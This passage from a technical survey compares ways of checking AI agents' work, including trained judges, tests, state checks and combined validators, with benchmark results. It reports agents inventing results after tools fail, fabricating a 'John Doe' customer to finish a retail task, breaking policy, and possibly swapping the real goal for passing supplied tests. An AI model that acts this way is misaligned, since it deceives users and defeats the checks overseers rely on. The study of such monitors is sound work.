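These results are for open models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proprietary model from the same period, solved 62.3% of the bugs with one attempt, more than the R2E-Gym ensemble. Both models in the ensemble were small by current standards.

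### Better judges

A newer judge can be much stronger than the one in R2E-Gym. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2026) measured how well different judges separate successful from failed runs. On SWE-bench Verified, R2E-Gym's judge had an AUROC of 0.643, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.759 without special training. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, at 0.551 and 0.595. The paper's own validator did best on both, but it needs a correct reference patch, which nobody has for a new bug.

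*SWE-World* (2026) trained a judge to predict the report that a test run would produce, without running any tests. Choosing among eight attempts per bug, this judge picked a correct patch for 68.2% of the bugs, and R2E-Gym's judge did so for 59.4%. A single attempt fixed 55.0%. The results from R2E-Gym's judge stopped improving after about five attempts per bug.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on about 100,000 runs, compared with 5,700 for R2E-Gym's judge. Their judge could also read records of up to 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while R2E-Gym's was limited to 32,000. Newer agents produce long runs, and the shorter limit would have let the SWE-RM judge score only 12.5% of them. The judge chose a correct patch for 67.4% of the bugs with the shorter limit and 74.4% with the full length.

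Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, avoid the problem of the agent's commentary by withholding it from the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the project and writes a list of criteria for a good patch, such as which method it should change and which behaviour it must preserve. Each criterion i has a weight w_i from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the bug report, the criteria and the patch, and sets s_i to 1 if the patch meets the criterion and to 0 if it does not. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

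S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

Sonnet also wrote tests for the same bugs. When used to choose among 16 attempts by an agent running on Qwen3-32B, the criteria led to a correct patch for 40.6% of the bugs and the tests for 33.6%. The criteria cost about $0.29 per bug, against $0.52 for the tests. Criteria that Sonnet wrote from the bug report alone, without exploring the project, did 4.0 points worse. GPT-5 chose correctly for 37.1% of the bugs when it scored the patches without any criteria, so part of the advantage came from having a capable judge.

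The following table compares tests and judges on the same patches. It gives the percentage of bugs for which each method chose a correct patch. For Raghavendra and colleagues, the judge is GPT-5 with the criteria, and the single-attempt figures are for a patch picked at random.

| Study | Agent's model | Attempts | Single attempt | Tests alone | Judge alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 51.0 |
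| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 40.6 | Higher than either, no figure stated |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6 | 49.0 | 54.2 | Not given |
| Shum and colleagues | OpenHands-LM-32B | 32 | Not given | 44.2 | 48.8 | Not tested |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 62.0 | Not tested |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 74.6 | Not tested |

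In the five newer settings, the judge scored 4.6 to 7.4 points higher than the tests. The comparison by Shum and colleagues favours the judge, because the judge is new and the tests come from an older system. The comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues is fairer, because Sonnet wrote both the tests and the criteria.

Tests remain useful even with a strong judge. Raghavendra and colleagues briefly report that a simple combination of tests and criteria can beat either alone. Shum and colleagues combined their judge with tests only as a reward for training an agent. The agent solved 54.8% of the bugs, compared with 51.8% after training with tests alone. On four other sets of tasks, the combined reward beat the better single reward by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The tests came with the training tasks and were not generated by an agent.

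A case from Raghavendra and colleagues shows how a judge can catch a flaw that tests miss. Saving a chart with a small inset crashed the plotting library Matplotlib. A patch stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero, and it passed the maintainers' tests. But Matplotlib then ignored the inset when laying out the saved image. The patch failed criteria that required the inset to keep its size and position.

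Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine cases from 100 bugs in which a patch passed the maintainers' tests but scored poorly on the criteria. GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed criteria as pointing to real problems, such as a missed root cause. It rated the other 46% as unhelpful, often because they required one particular fix.

The Matplotlib patch also shows a limit of the benchmark, which counts that patch as correct and would penalise an ensemble for rejecting it. The benchmark also rejects some correct patches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) notes that some maintainers' tests check details that the bug report never specifies, such as the exact wording of an error message. The percentages in these studies therefore measure agreement with the maintainers' tests, which is close to correctness but not the same.

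### Stronger agents

None of these experiments used an agent as capable as the best ones of late 2026, so whether the gain lasts is partly inference. Weak validators clearly become less useful as agents improve. On patches from Qwen3-Coder-Max, the strongest agent in the table, selecting with an older judge gave a correct patch for 66.2% of the bugs, and selecting with the Agentless tests did so for 65.0%. Both did worse than a single attempt with no selection, which was correct for 67.0%.

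The rise in false acceptances that Iyengar found with more capable models can be steep. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Scores from trained judges showed a similar rise on mathematics problems, but that rise disappeared after Iyengar adjusted each judge's threshold to the model that wrote the answers. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, which is a reason to expect that using a judge alongside tests will become even more necessary as agents improve, although nobody has confirmed this for software repair.

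### The cost of checking

Combining validators can use more tokens than generating the patches. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LatentSift* for a workflow modelled on R2E-Gym. In this workflow, a judge scores 16 attempts and keeps half, existing and generated tests eliminate more, and the judge's scores determine the choice among the remaining patches. For DeepSWE-Preview, a newer open agent, checking used about 1,035,000 tokens per bug, compared with about 850,000 to generate all 16 attempts. The judge used four fifths of the checking tokens because it had to read every run in full.

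LatentSift replaces the judge's first pass with a filter that uses almost no extra computation. While an agent works, its language model computes internal values called hidden states. The filter compares these with stored hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs. It does so separately for the agent's reasoning, the responses from the environment and the agent's commands. An attempt ranks highly only if all three look more like success than failure. The filter averages this rank with one from a small trained scorer and keeps the better half of the attempts. The judge then reads only the patches that survive the tests, about four per bug for the first two agents in this table:

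| Agent | Correct, with judge as first filter (%) | Tokens per bug | Correct, with LatentSift (%) | Tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.26 | 1,035,100 | 60.06 | 391,900 |
| R2E-Gym-32B | 46.56 | 599,600 | 47.73 | 304,900 |
| CWM | 54.21 | 930,000 | 54.21 | 466,800 |

LatentSift used 49% to 62% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Its gains of about four and six bugs are too small to show that it selects better. It also requires access to the model's hidden states, which providers of proprietary models don't normally offer.

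Han and colleagues compared whole workflows without running the tests or the judge alone, so their results don't show whether the combination beats its best component on these agents. On R2E-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym's own judge was no help as the first filter. Using it led to a correct choice for 46.56% of the bugs, compared with 47.60% when the attempts with the fewest steps were kept instead. For DeepSWE-Preview, filtering with its judge did slightly better, at 59.26% compared with 58.39% for the step count.

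The first filtering step is easy, which helps explain why a crude rule can do it. Among the DeepSWE-Preview bugs with at least one correct patch, the judge's top half still contained a correct patch 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a random half. An expensive judge adds little at this stage, and its scores are more useful at the end, when only a few similar patches remain.

Agreement between patches is another source of evidence. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that recur across patches to select a patch or assemble a new one. On patches from several sources, this method recovered more correct fixes than the test-based and language-model selectors it was compared with, at a small fraction of the cost.

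### Complementary errors or more computation

The gain in R2E-Gym has two possible explanations. The tests and the judge may each catch errors that the other misses. Or the ensemble may do better only because it uses more computation for checking, in which case using the same amount on one kind of validator might have worked as well.

Han and colleagues report that, for R2E-Gym-32B, the judge used about 366,000 tokens to assess 16 attempts and writing the tests used about 244,000, so the combination used about 600,000. A fair comparison would give each validator that full budget on its own, which is roughly two and a half times what the tests used and about 1.6 times what the judge used. Jain and colleagues did not run such a control. They showed that each validator stops improving as the number of patches grows, but not that it stops improving when it checks the same patches more thoroughly.

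Some of the results suggest that the amount of computation matters. With 16 repair attempts, the combination chose correctly for 47.6% of the bugs. Five more runs of the agent that writes tests raised this to 49.3%, while five more repair attempts raised it only to 48.4%. Additional tests can break some of the ties that would otherwise be left to the judge, so tests alone might also have improved with more computation.

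Extra computation seems less useful for the judge. R2E-Gym's judge calculates its score from fixed probabilities, so scoring the same run again gives essentially the same result. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a judge that reasons before answering also gained little from more reasoning. When GPT-5 graded patches with high instead of low reasoning effort, the share of correct choices rose from 54.2% to 55.0%, well within the margin of error. Outside software, Iyengar found that a majority vote over nine calls to language validators beat a single call by up to 4.8 points on difficult science questions, but made almost no difference on mathematics problems.

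With LatentSift, the ensemble kept its accuracy while using about half the tokens, which is further evidence that computation alone doesn't explain the gains. In R2E-Gym, much of the gain probably comes from the tests and the judge providing complementary information. The judge added 6.1 points just by choosing among patches that the tests could not separate, and the existing tests added more than 4 points by catching damage to other parts of the program that the judge had missed. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain in a comparison with equal computation. Jain and colleagues also don't report how often the tests and the judge chose wrong patches for the same bug.

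## State checks combined with language models for agents that use tools

Many agents change records in other software instead of writing code. Their execution validator is usually a state check, which compares the database, files or settings after the run with what the request called for. Several research groups have combined state checks, or similar rule-based programs, with language validators that read the record of the run.

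### Why the record may not show what changed

The record contains the agent's commands and its tools' responses, which don't necessarily show what the commands did. Suppose the agent uploads its heating program to the building's controller, which responds "upload complete". The record doesn't show whether the controller has started the new program or whether the old one is still running alongside it. Reading the controller's settings would answer both questions.

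A validator can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a validator for agents that operate computers, the user asked for one video but the agent recorded three clips. Two other validators passed the run, although the machine's media store contained the extra clips. In another case, the agent queued media in the right order, but the same two validators failed the run, even though the app's playback database showed the correct order.

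*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes validators for agent tasks, separates a validator's possible inputs into the task, the initial state, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the final state. The initial state matters because a check that reads only the final state can't distinguish the agent's changes from what was already there. Most state checks also need an expected result. Yin and colleagues describe a generated program that rejected a correct exchange because it had no usable expected state. Another agent wrote a working program after first carrying out the exchange in the live environment and saving the resulting state.

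A state check can also be too weak. One task in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) asks for a log archiver written in C that uses particular system functions. The check tests only whether a process with the right name is running, the output files exist and the totals are correct, so a program written in another language could pass.

One way to combine state checks with language models is to use each for what it can assess. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) rebuilds a customer's basket by reapplying each successful tool result in order, and uses a language model only to assess things like the quality of the agent's replies. *ARE* (2025) compares each change the agent makes with a reference action, using a program for details that must match exactly and a language model for free text such as the body of an email.

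Another approach is to give one language model access to both the record of the agent's actions and the state of the environment. The judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) receives a summary of the actions and has tools for inspecting the environment. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) advises against this arrangement. It found that judges reading the record and judges reading the final state miss harm in different episodes, which is a reason to use both. But a single judge with access to both tended to stop inspecting the state once it had an account of what happened. Verdicts based on the record also changed with its framing, which is a weakness when the agent being judged wrote part of it.

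### Agent World Model: three rewards compared

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a state check, a language validator and the two together. Its system, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to write 1,000 small applications, such as shops and booking services, each with its own database and about 35 tools. GPT-5 also wrote 10,000 tasks and a checking program for each. The program compares the database before and after the agent's run and returns the changed records and other signs of success or failure.

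In the combined validator, GPT-5 uses these findings and the record to classify the outcome as a completed task, a partly completed task, an agent error or an environment fault. A completed task earns a reward of 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. The state check always runs before the language model classifies the outcome, which avoids the problem of a judge that stops checking. However, the agent's account could still influence how the model interprets the findings.

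Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using each kind of reward at each size. They tested the agents on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests function calling, τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and MCP-Universe uses real tools for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis. The table gives overall scores in percent, with one attempt per task on τ²-bench.

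| Agent's size | Benchmark | Before training | Language model alone | State check alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| 4B | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 4B | MCP-Universe | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 8B | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 8B | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 8B | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
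| 14B | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 14B | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| 14B | MCP-Universe | 8.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The combined reward did best in eight of the nine comparisons and tied with the language model in the other, MCP-Universe with the smallest agent. On BFCLv3 and τ²-bench, it beat the better single reward by 3.9 to 8.8 points. Its leads on MCP-Universe are much weaker evidence because that benchmark has only 179 tasks, and the combined reward beat the language model by one task with the 8B agent and three with the 14B agent.

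The combined reward improved on the untrained agent in all nine comparisons, while the language model's reward alone did so in five and the state check's reward alone in four. The state check alone did worse than the language model alone in six of the nine comparisons, including all three with the largest agent, so the results don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that it was better.

They give examples of how the two kinds of check correct each other. In one run, the agent tried to create an exercise routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A strict state check would have failed the run, but the record showed that the request had succeeded without requiring a change. In another, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Every later call succeeded, so the record looked fine, but the database showed that the intended event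 had not changed.

These results may overstate how much the language model would add in better-built software. A language model reviewed a sample of the applications and found at least one bug in 74% of them, and such bugs affect a strict state check most. The state check alone also gave no partial credit, so some of the combined reward's lead could come from the 0.1 it gives for partly completed tasks. The table has one result per setting, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

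The experiment also measured the trained agents, not the validators' errors. Wang and colleagues did test the combined judge's consistency by having it assess 100 runs five times each. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, two verdicts on the same run agreed 95.5% of the time. This makes random errors less of a concern, but it doesn't rule out errors the judge makes consistently.

### How Agent-as-a-Verifier checks a run

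In Agent World Model, the checks exist before the agent starts, whereas the system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) devises them for each run. The latter system combines a language validator with an execution validator that can run programs and inspect the files the agent left behind. Six language-model roles propose, run and review the checks, but an ordinary program calculates the verdict by fixed rules.

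First, one role in the system extracts claims from the task, the record and the final answer, and writes them as a graph that shows which claims depend on others. For the heating program, the final claim might be that the program works as requested, and a supporting claim might be that it handles a failed sensor. Code then adds a reference to each recorded tool call, so that claims about past actions rest on the record and not on the agent's summary. The system does all this before running any checks, so their results cannot influence which claims it tests.

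Another role turns each claim into required checks. Each check has a condition, a label for whether the task makes the condition mandatory or advisable, and the weakest type of evidence that can settle it. Some conditions need evidence from the delivered files or the running system, while the record is enough for others. For the final claim, this role receives only the task and basic information about the initial state, not the agent's work or report, so the agent can't replace "keeps the rooms warm" with an easier goal such as "passes the supplied tests".

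A critic then looks for gaps in the list of checks by trying to describe a wrong result that would pass them all or a correct result that would fail one. For example, a program that works only while every sensor works could pass a list with no test for sensor failure. The system repairs the list and repeats the process for up to four rounds. If an objection still stands, the claim remains unverified.

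One role then proposes a procedure for each check, such as running the program with a missing reading. A second role carries it out and saves the evidence. A third, the reviewer, examines whether the procedure tested the condition and can order up to three repeats. A crash, a timeout or a failed review never counts as evidence in the agent's favour.

The fixed rules then give the final claim one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst:

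| Verdict | When the system gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the final state |
| Supported | Every check holds, but some of the evidence depends on stated assumptions |
| Partial | Every completed check holds, but at least one could not be carried out |
| Unverified | A check or its review failed, or all the evidence comes from the record |
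| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory condition is false |

"Unverified" means that the system abstains. It does so when the record is its only evidence, even if every check holds. A false supporting claim also doesn't refute the final claim, because an agent can give a bad argument for a correct result.

### Results on Terminal-Bench

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. They took five existing runs of each task and replayed the commands to reconstruct the final state. The system ranked the runs by verdict and used a further score to break ties.

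The comparison method comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). A language validator reads only the records, two runs at a time, and scores the runs on a scale with up to 20 levels. An ordinary judge reports the single most likely score, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If a model gives 60% to a score of 12 and 40% to 13, the result is 12.4.

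All five runs passed the benchmark's tests on 50 tasks, and none passed on 3 tasks, so the choice between runs affects the result only on the other 36.

| Validator | Model | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, with state inspection | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Kwok and colleagues, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Kwok and colleagues, averaged scores | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 78 | About 28 |

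The six-task lead over the same model is partly due to that model's scores not being averaged. Sun and colleagues used written scores for GPT-5.6 Luna because it didn't provide the probabilities needed for averaging. In an earlier test by Kwok and colleagues with Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging over a 20-level scale raised the accuracy of pairwise comparisons from 73.1% to 77.5%. The lead over the version with averaged scores is only about two tasks, which could easily be chance, and that version used a different model.

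The scoring rule may also favour the new system. A task counts as solved if any of the runs tied for first place passes, and a system with five verdicts can leave more ties than one with fine-grained scores. In actual use, the new system would have to submit one run.

### Which part produced the gain?

Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much each part of their system contributes to its results. They leave to future work the experiments that remove the claim graph, the critic, the evidence rules or the review, as well as a comparison at equal computation. Their system differs from the one it was compared with in several ways at once: it inspects the final state, follows a more elaborate procedure and uses far more computation. It takes tens of minutes to check one run, whereas the other method needs about five comparisons per task, each lasting seconds. The experiment also doesn't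 show whether the combination beats the best single check, because there is no result for an execution validator alone.

The system chose wrongly on six mixed tasks, and these errors suggest where it is weak. In two, it verified a failed run because its checks relied on something the agent had produced. For example, it compared a recovered database with the agent's repaired copy. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read the task too literally. One task named three Python libraries, and the system refuted a solution that also imported a built-in module. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks, one of which required an image model unavailable in the test environment.

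Sun and colleagues repeated some of these cases with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in all six roles. On a task that asked for the fifth most similar document in a list, Luna had verified the agent's answer by checking it against the agent's own faulty ranking, while Terra abstained. But both models trusted the repaired database and rejected the extra import. All the roles run on one model, so a misreading of the task can affect the list of checks, the critic and the review together.

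Some apparent mistakes may be faults in the benchmark. One task requires fast code that finds a particular eigenvalue and eigenvector of a matrix to within a stated accuracy. The benchmark tests correctness on one matrix of each size, and it accepted a run that the system refuted. The system tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix with entries of very different magnitudes for which the code returned an inaccurate eigenvector. The refutation was correct under the task's wording, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

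The system can also give feedback while an agent is still working. With feedback, the same agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, and 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8. Each task ran once per condition, and the feedback made runs about ten times as long. The results show that the feedback helped, but they don't show that it was a better use of the time than more attempts or a simpler validator.

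### FormalJudge and the problem of model-made labels

Some tasks have many requirements that are easy to check individually but hard to keep in mind together. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to establish individual facts and a logic program to combine them. Unlike the previous two systems, it reads only the record, so it cannot detect a change that the record omits.

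In FormalJudge's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. FormalJudge reads dates and prices directly from the tool responses where possible and asks a language model simple yes-or-no questions about the rest. The language model also writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving statements about programs. A solver then finds that the trip meets the budget requirement but not the date requirement, so FormalJudge judges that the agent failed.

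Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with several ways of using Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge. Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe actions, VitaBench covers requirements in tasks such as food delivery and travel, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results after a tool fails. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over runs by seven agent models.

| Benchmark | Language model alone | With a structured record | With Python checks it writes itself | FormalJudge |
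|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 59.9 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| VitaBench | 66.2 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Deceivers | 65.4 | 73.9 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

FormalJudge gains 9 to 28 points over a language model alone and 5 to 19 points over a language model that writes and runs Python checks. The second baseline already combines a language model with execution checks, so only the 5 to 19 points come from FormalJudge's particular design.

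The largest gain, on Deceivers, is the least convincing. Zhou and colleagues created the deceptive runs by breaking the agent's tools, and labelled a run deceptive if the agent then gave a substantial answer without disclosing the problem. One of FormalJudge's rules checks for almost exactly these conditions, whereas the plain judge was only asked to decide whether the agent was honest. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking agreed with 98.2% of a sample of the labels, compared with the 65.4% it reached as the plain judge. A language validator with better instructions and more time to reason might therefore do as well as FormalJudge on this test.

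Language models produced the labels for VitaBench, so "accuracy" on this benchmark means agreement with model judgments. The main text describes a majority vote of three frontier models, but the appendix describes labels from Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the same model that FormalJudge and the other judges use.

A validator's agreement with the labelling model can be a poor guide to its correctness. Suppose the labelling model is right on 90% of runs and the validator on 85%, with yes-or-no verdicts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of runs. If the validator repeats every error of the labelling model and adds some of its own, they agree on 95%. A perfect validator would agree with the labelling model on only 90% of runs, less often than the validator that repeats its errors.

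The labels could favour FormalJudge over the other judges because its method resembles the labelling model's. The labelling model worked through ten layers of requirements, including budgets, times and quantities, and FormalJudge also splits a task into separate requirements. Shared errors don't necessarily favour FormalJudge, because all the judges run on the same model. Human labels for a few hundred runs would help to distinguish a real gain from one caused by the similar method.

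Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes splits a request wrongly or misreads the record. The proof guarantees only that the verdict follows from the facts and rules the solver received. If the model wrongly records the hotel date as 16 March, the solver will produce a valid proof that the wrong booking is acceptable.

### The cost of checking every step

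A validator that runs after the agent has finished can't undo a payment, so some systems check each action before it happens. This gives a correct run many chances to fail a check. If each check wrongly stops a correct step with probability q, and the errors are independent, the chance that a correct run of n steps finishes without interruption is

(1 − q)^n.

With q = 5% and 20 steps, about 36% of correct runs (0.95^20) finish uninterrupted. If every step must pass two such checks with independent errors, the share falls to about 13%. For 90% to finish with one check per step, q would have to be about 0.5%.

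In practice, false rejections probably cluster in unusual tasks, so more correct runs finish uninterrupted than if errors were independent. Suppose half of the correct runs are never falsely rejected and the other half face a 10% chance of false rejection at every step. The average rate is still 5%, but about 56% of correct runs finish uninterrupted. Designers can also check fewer steps. If only three of the 20 actions change anything important, and the validator checks only those, 86% of correct runs finish uninterrupted even with independent errors.

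If the agent can recover from 80% of false rejections by explaining or revising the action, the chance of losing a correct run falls from 5% to 1% per step, and about 82% of the 20-step runs finish.

Stopping an agent at every reported problem would be impractical with a sensitive validator. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) applied rules and language-model checks to the individual model calls of an IBM agent as it worked on 24 tasks in simulated apps. The checks had detection rates of 64% to 88%, but the agent solved 14 of the tasks when it ran on GPT-4o. Mulian and colleagues explain that many of the detected problems were minor and caused no failure. They separate critical problems, such as invalid code, from moderate and minor ones. A system could block an action only for a critical problem and log the rest.

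### The Verifier Tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how checks before each action affect whole tasks. Their validator uses only language checks and runs on the same model as the agent. The study is still useful for judging mixed ensembles because it scores each run with two other checks. A state check compares the final database with the correct one, and a program searches the record for violations of company policy.

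The agents, which ran on GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, handled 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with another language model playing the customer. In the simplest of the three designs, the model acts directly. In the other two, it plans, proposes an action and checks the proposal, using general instructions in one design and explicit policy rules in the other. The agent can revise a rejected proposal up to three times, after which the system carries out the last version anyway. Sah and colleagues ran every combination of task, model and design three times, for 2,970 runs in total.

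The following table compares acting directly with the design that uses explicit rules. A run is a safe success if the final state is correct and the agent broke no rule.

| Model and domain | Success, acting directly (%) | Success, with checks (%) | Safe success, acting directly (%) | Safe success, with checks (%) | Tokens, relative to acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8× |
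| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0× |

The checks had little effect on success and gave a modest gain in safe success in only one of the four settings. The design with general instructions did about as well. Validation accounts for only part of the extra tokens, because both designs also add a planning step.

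In the columns for acting directly, every successful run by GPT-OSS-20B broke at least one rule, so a validator that checked only the final database would have accepted all of them. Mohammadi found the same weakness in state checks with artificial faults, but here the agents made the mistakes themselves.

Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks involved invented details. In one, a customer hesitated to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The software accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

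Sah and colleagues report that the validator intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, and conclude that agents fail mainly because they can't find a permitted alternative after a rejection. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The agent used up its three revisions and forced an action through in only 28 runs, yet nearly all the successful runs by GPT-OSS-20B contained violations. They also describe the 94% as a share of actions in some places and as a share of runs in others.

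A simpler explanation is that the validator approved many of the violations. Its printed instructions require it to approve tools that search for customer data, because an agent needs them to identify the customer. The invented "John Doe" entered through such a search. If this is right, the validator's false acceptance rate was a bigger problem than the agents' inability to recover.

The study did not measure the false rejection rate, so it can't confirm the steep losses in the 20-step calculation. Runs with a validator rejection but no software error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections, so the rejections themselves may have lowered the success rate by less than this 2.6-point gap. Revision is a likely reason the effect was small, as more than 95% of the 2,414 streaks of rejections ended after one rejection.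 Runs with both a rejection and a software error succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

These were small models with success rates below 30%, and a stronger agent might recover better and commit fewer violations for the validator to find. Sah and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a program that rejects any customer or order number that the agent did not obtain from an earlier tool response. The program would also need to accept details that the customer supplied, or it would block legitimate searches. Together with the language validator, it would form a mixed ensemble aimed at the most common violation in the retail tasks.

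## Ensembles that include retrieval or simulation

Most measurements of mixed ensembles are of execution checks paired with language checks. Few studies add retrieval or simulation, and some systems that appear to combine several kinds of validator apply only one to each claim.

### Reasoning Court: two searching agents and a judge

Lin and colleagues give one example of an ensemble-based validator, *Reasoning Court* (Wu and Cardie, 2025), in which two agents answer each question separately. Each agent alternates between reasoning and looking up passages, mostly in Wikipedia, for up to seven steps. A judge, which runs on the same language model but can't search, then reads the question, both answers and both agents' complete records, including the passages. It chooses the better-supported answer or, if it finds both inadequate, writes its own.

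Wu and Cardie tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FEVER. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require facts from several passages. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a statement, refutes it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
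| One searching agent | 36.2 | 70.0 | 30.4 |
| Most common answer of three searching agents | 38.6 | 65.8 | 30.6 |
| Two searching agents, judge reads only their answers | 37.4 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Two agents that reason without searching, judge reads their reasoning | 36.4 | 64.8 | 10.2 |
| Full system | 42.2 | 74.0 | 36.0 |

The judge raised one agent's accuracy by 4.0 to 6.0 points. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a judge that saw only the answers added about one point, so most of the gain came from reading the records or from being able to write a new answer.

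The FEVER results are harder to interpret because Wu and Cardie also improved the agents' instructions for that set. The new instructions alone raised one agent's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.0%, more than the judge added. With the old instructions, the judge added only 0.8 points. The voting agents and the answers-only judge both scored below a single agent on FEVER, which suggests they used the old instructions.

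When exactly one agent was right, the judge usually gave the correct answer (80 of 95 cases on FEVER and 48 of 53 on HotpotQA). When both agents gave the same wrong answer, it almost never corrected them (1 of 88 cases on FEVER and none of 115 on HotpotQA). These shared mistakes account for about two thirds of the judge's errors on FEVER.

Reasoning Court's agents use retrieval to produce their answers, but nothing searches again to test them, so the system is not a mixed ensemble. The judge is a language validator that selects between two candidates and sometimes adds a third. It made a mistake on the claim that the film *The Road to El Dorado* stars Jim Cummings. One agent found that Cummings voiced a character, but the judge sided with the other, which had stopped early and answered that there was not enough information. A retrieval validator could itself have searched for the actor's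 name.

### FacTool: a different tool for each type of claim

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, does use several kinds of validator. A language model splits an output into claims, turns each claim into a query for a suitable tool, and compares the claim with the result. FacTool checks answers to factual questions with a web search. It checks literature reviews with Google Scholar, and a citation passes only if the title, year and authors all match. For mathematics, it rewrites each calculation as a line of Python and runs it.

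Programs don't come with reference outputs to check against, so FacTool generates them. The language model writes three test inputs and three solutions. FacTool runs the solutions on each input and treats the most common output as correct. The program under test must match that output on every input. This execution check can be wrong if the solutions share an error, as when all three failed on zero for a function that converts numbers to binary.

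Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with GPT-4, which judged the same outputs without tools after seeing three worked examples. GPT-4 also wrote FacTool's queries and interpreted its search results. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on single claims and on whole outputs. An answer or review counts as wrong if any of its claims is false.

| Output | Tool | Claims, GPT-4 alone | Claims, FacTool | Whole outputs, GPT-4 alone | Whole outputs, FacTool |
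|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Web search | 79.8 | 84.1 | 64 | 78 |
| Programs | Test runs | 77.4 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics solutions | Python | 92.6 | 98.2 | 65 | 78 |
| Literature reviews | Google Scholar | 44.8 | 98.4 | 49 | 99 |

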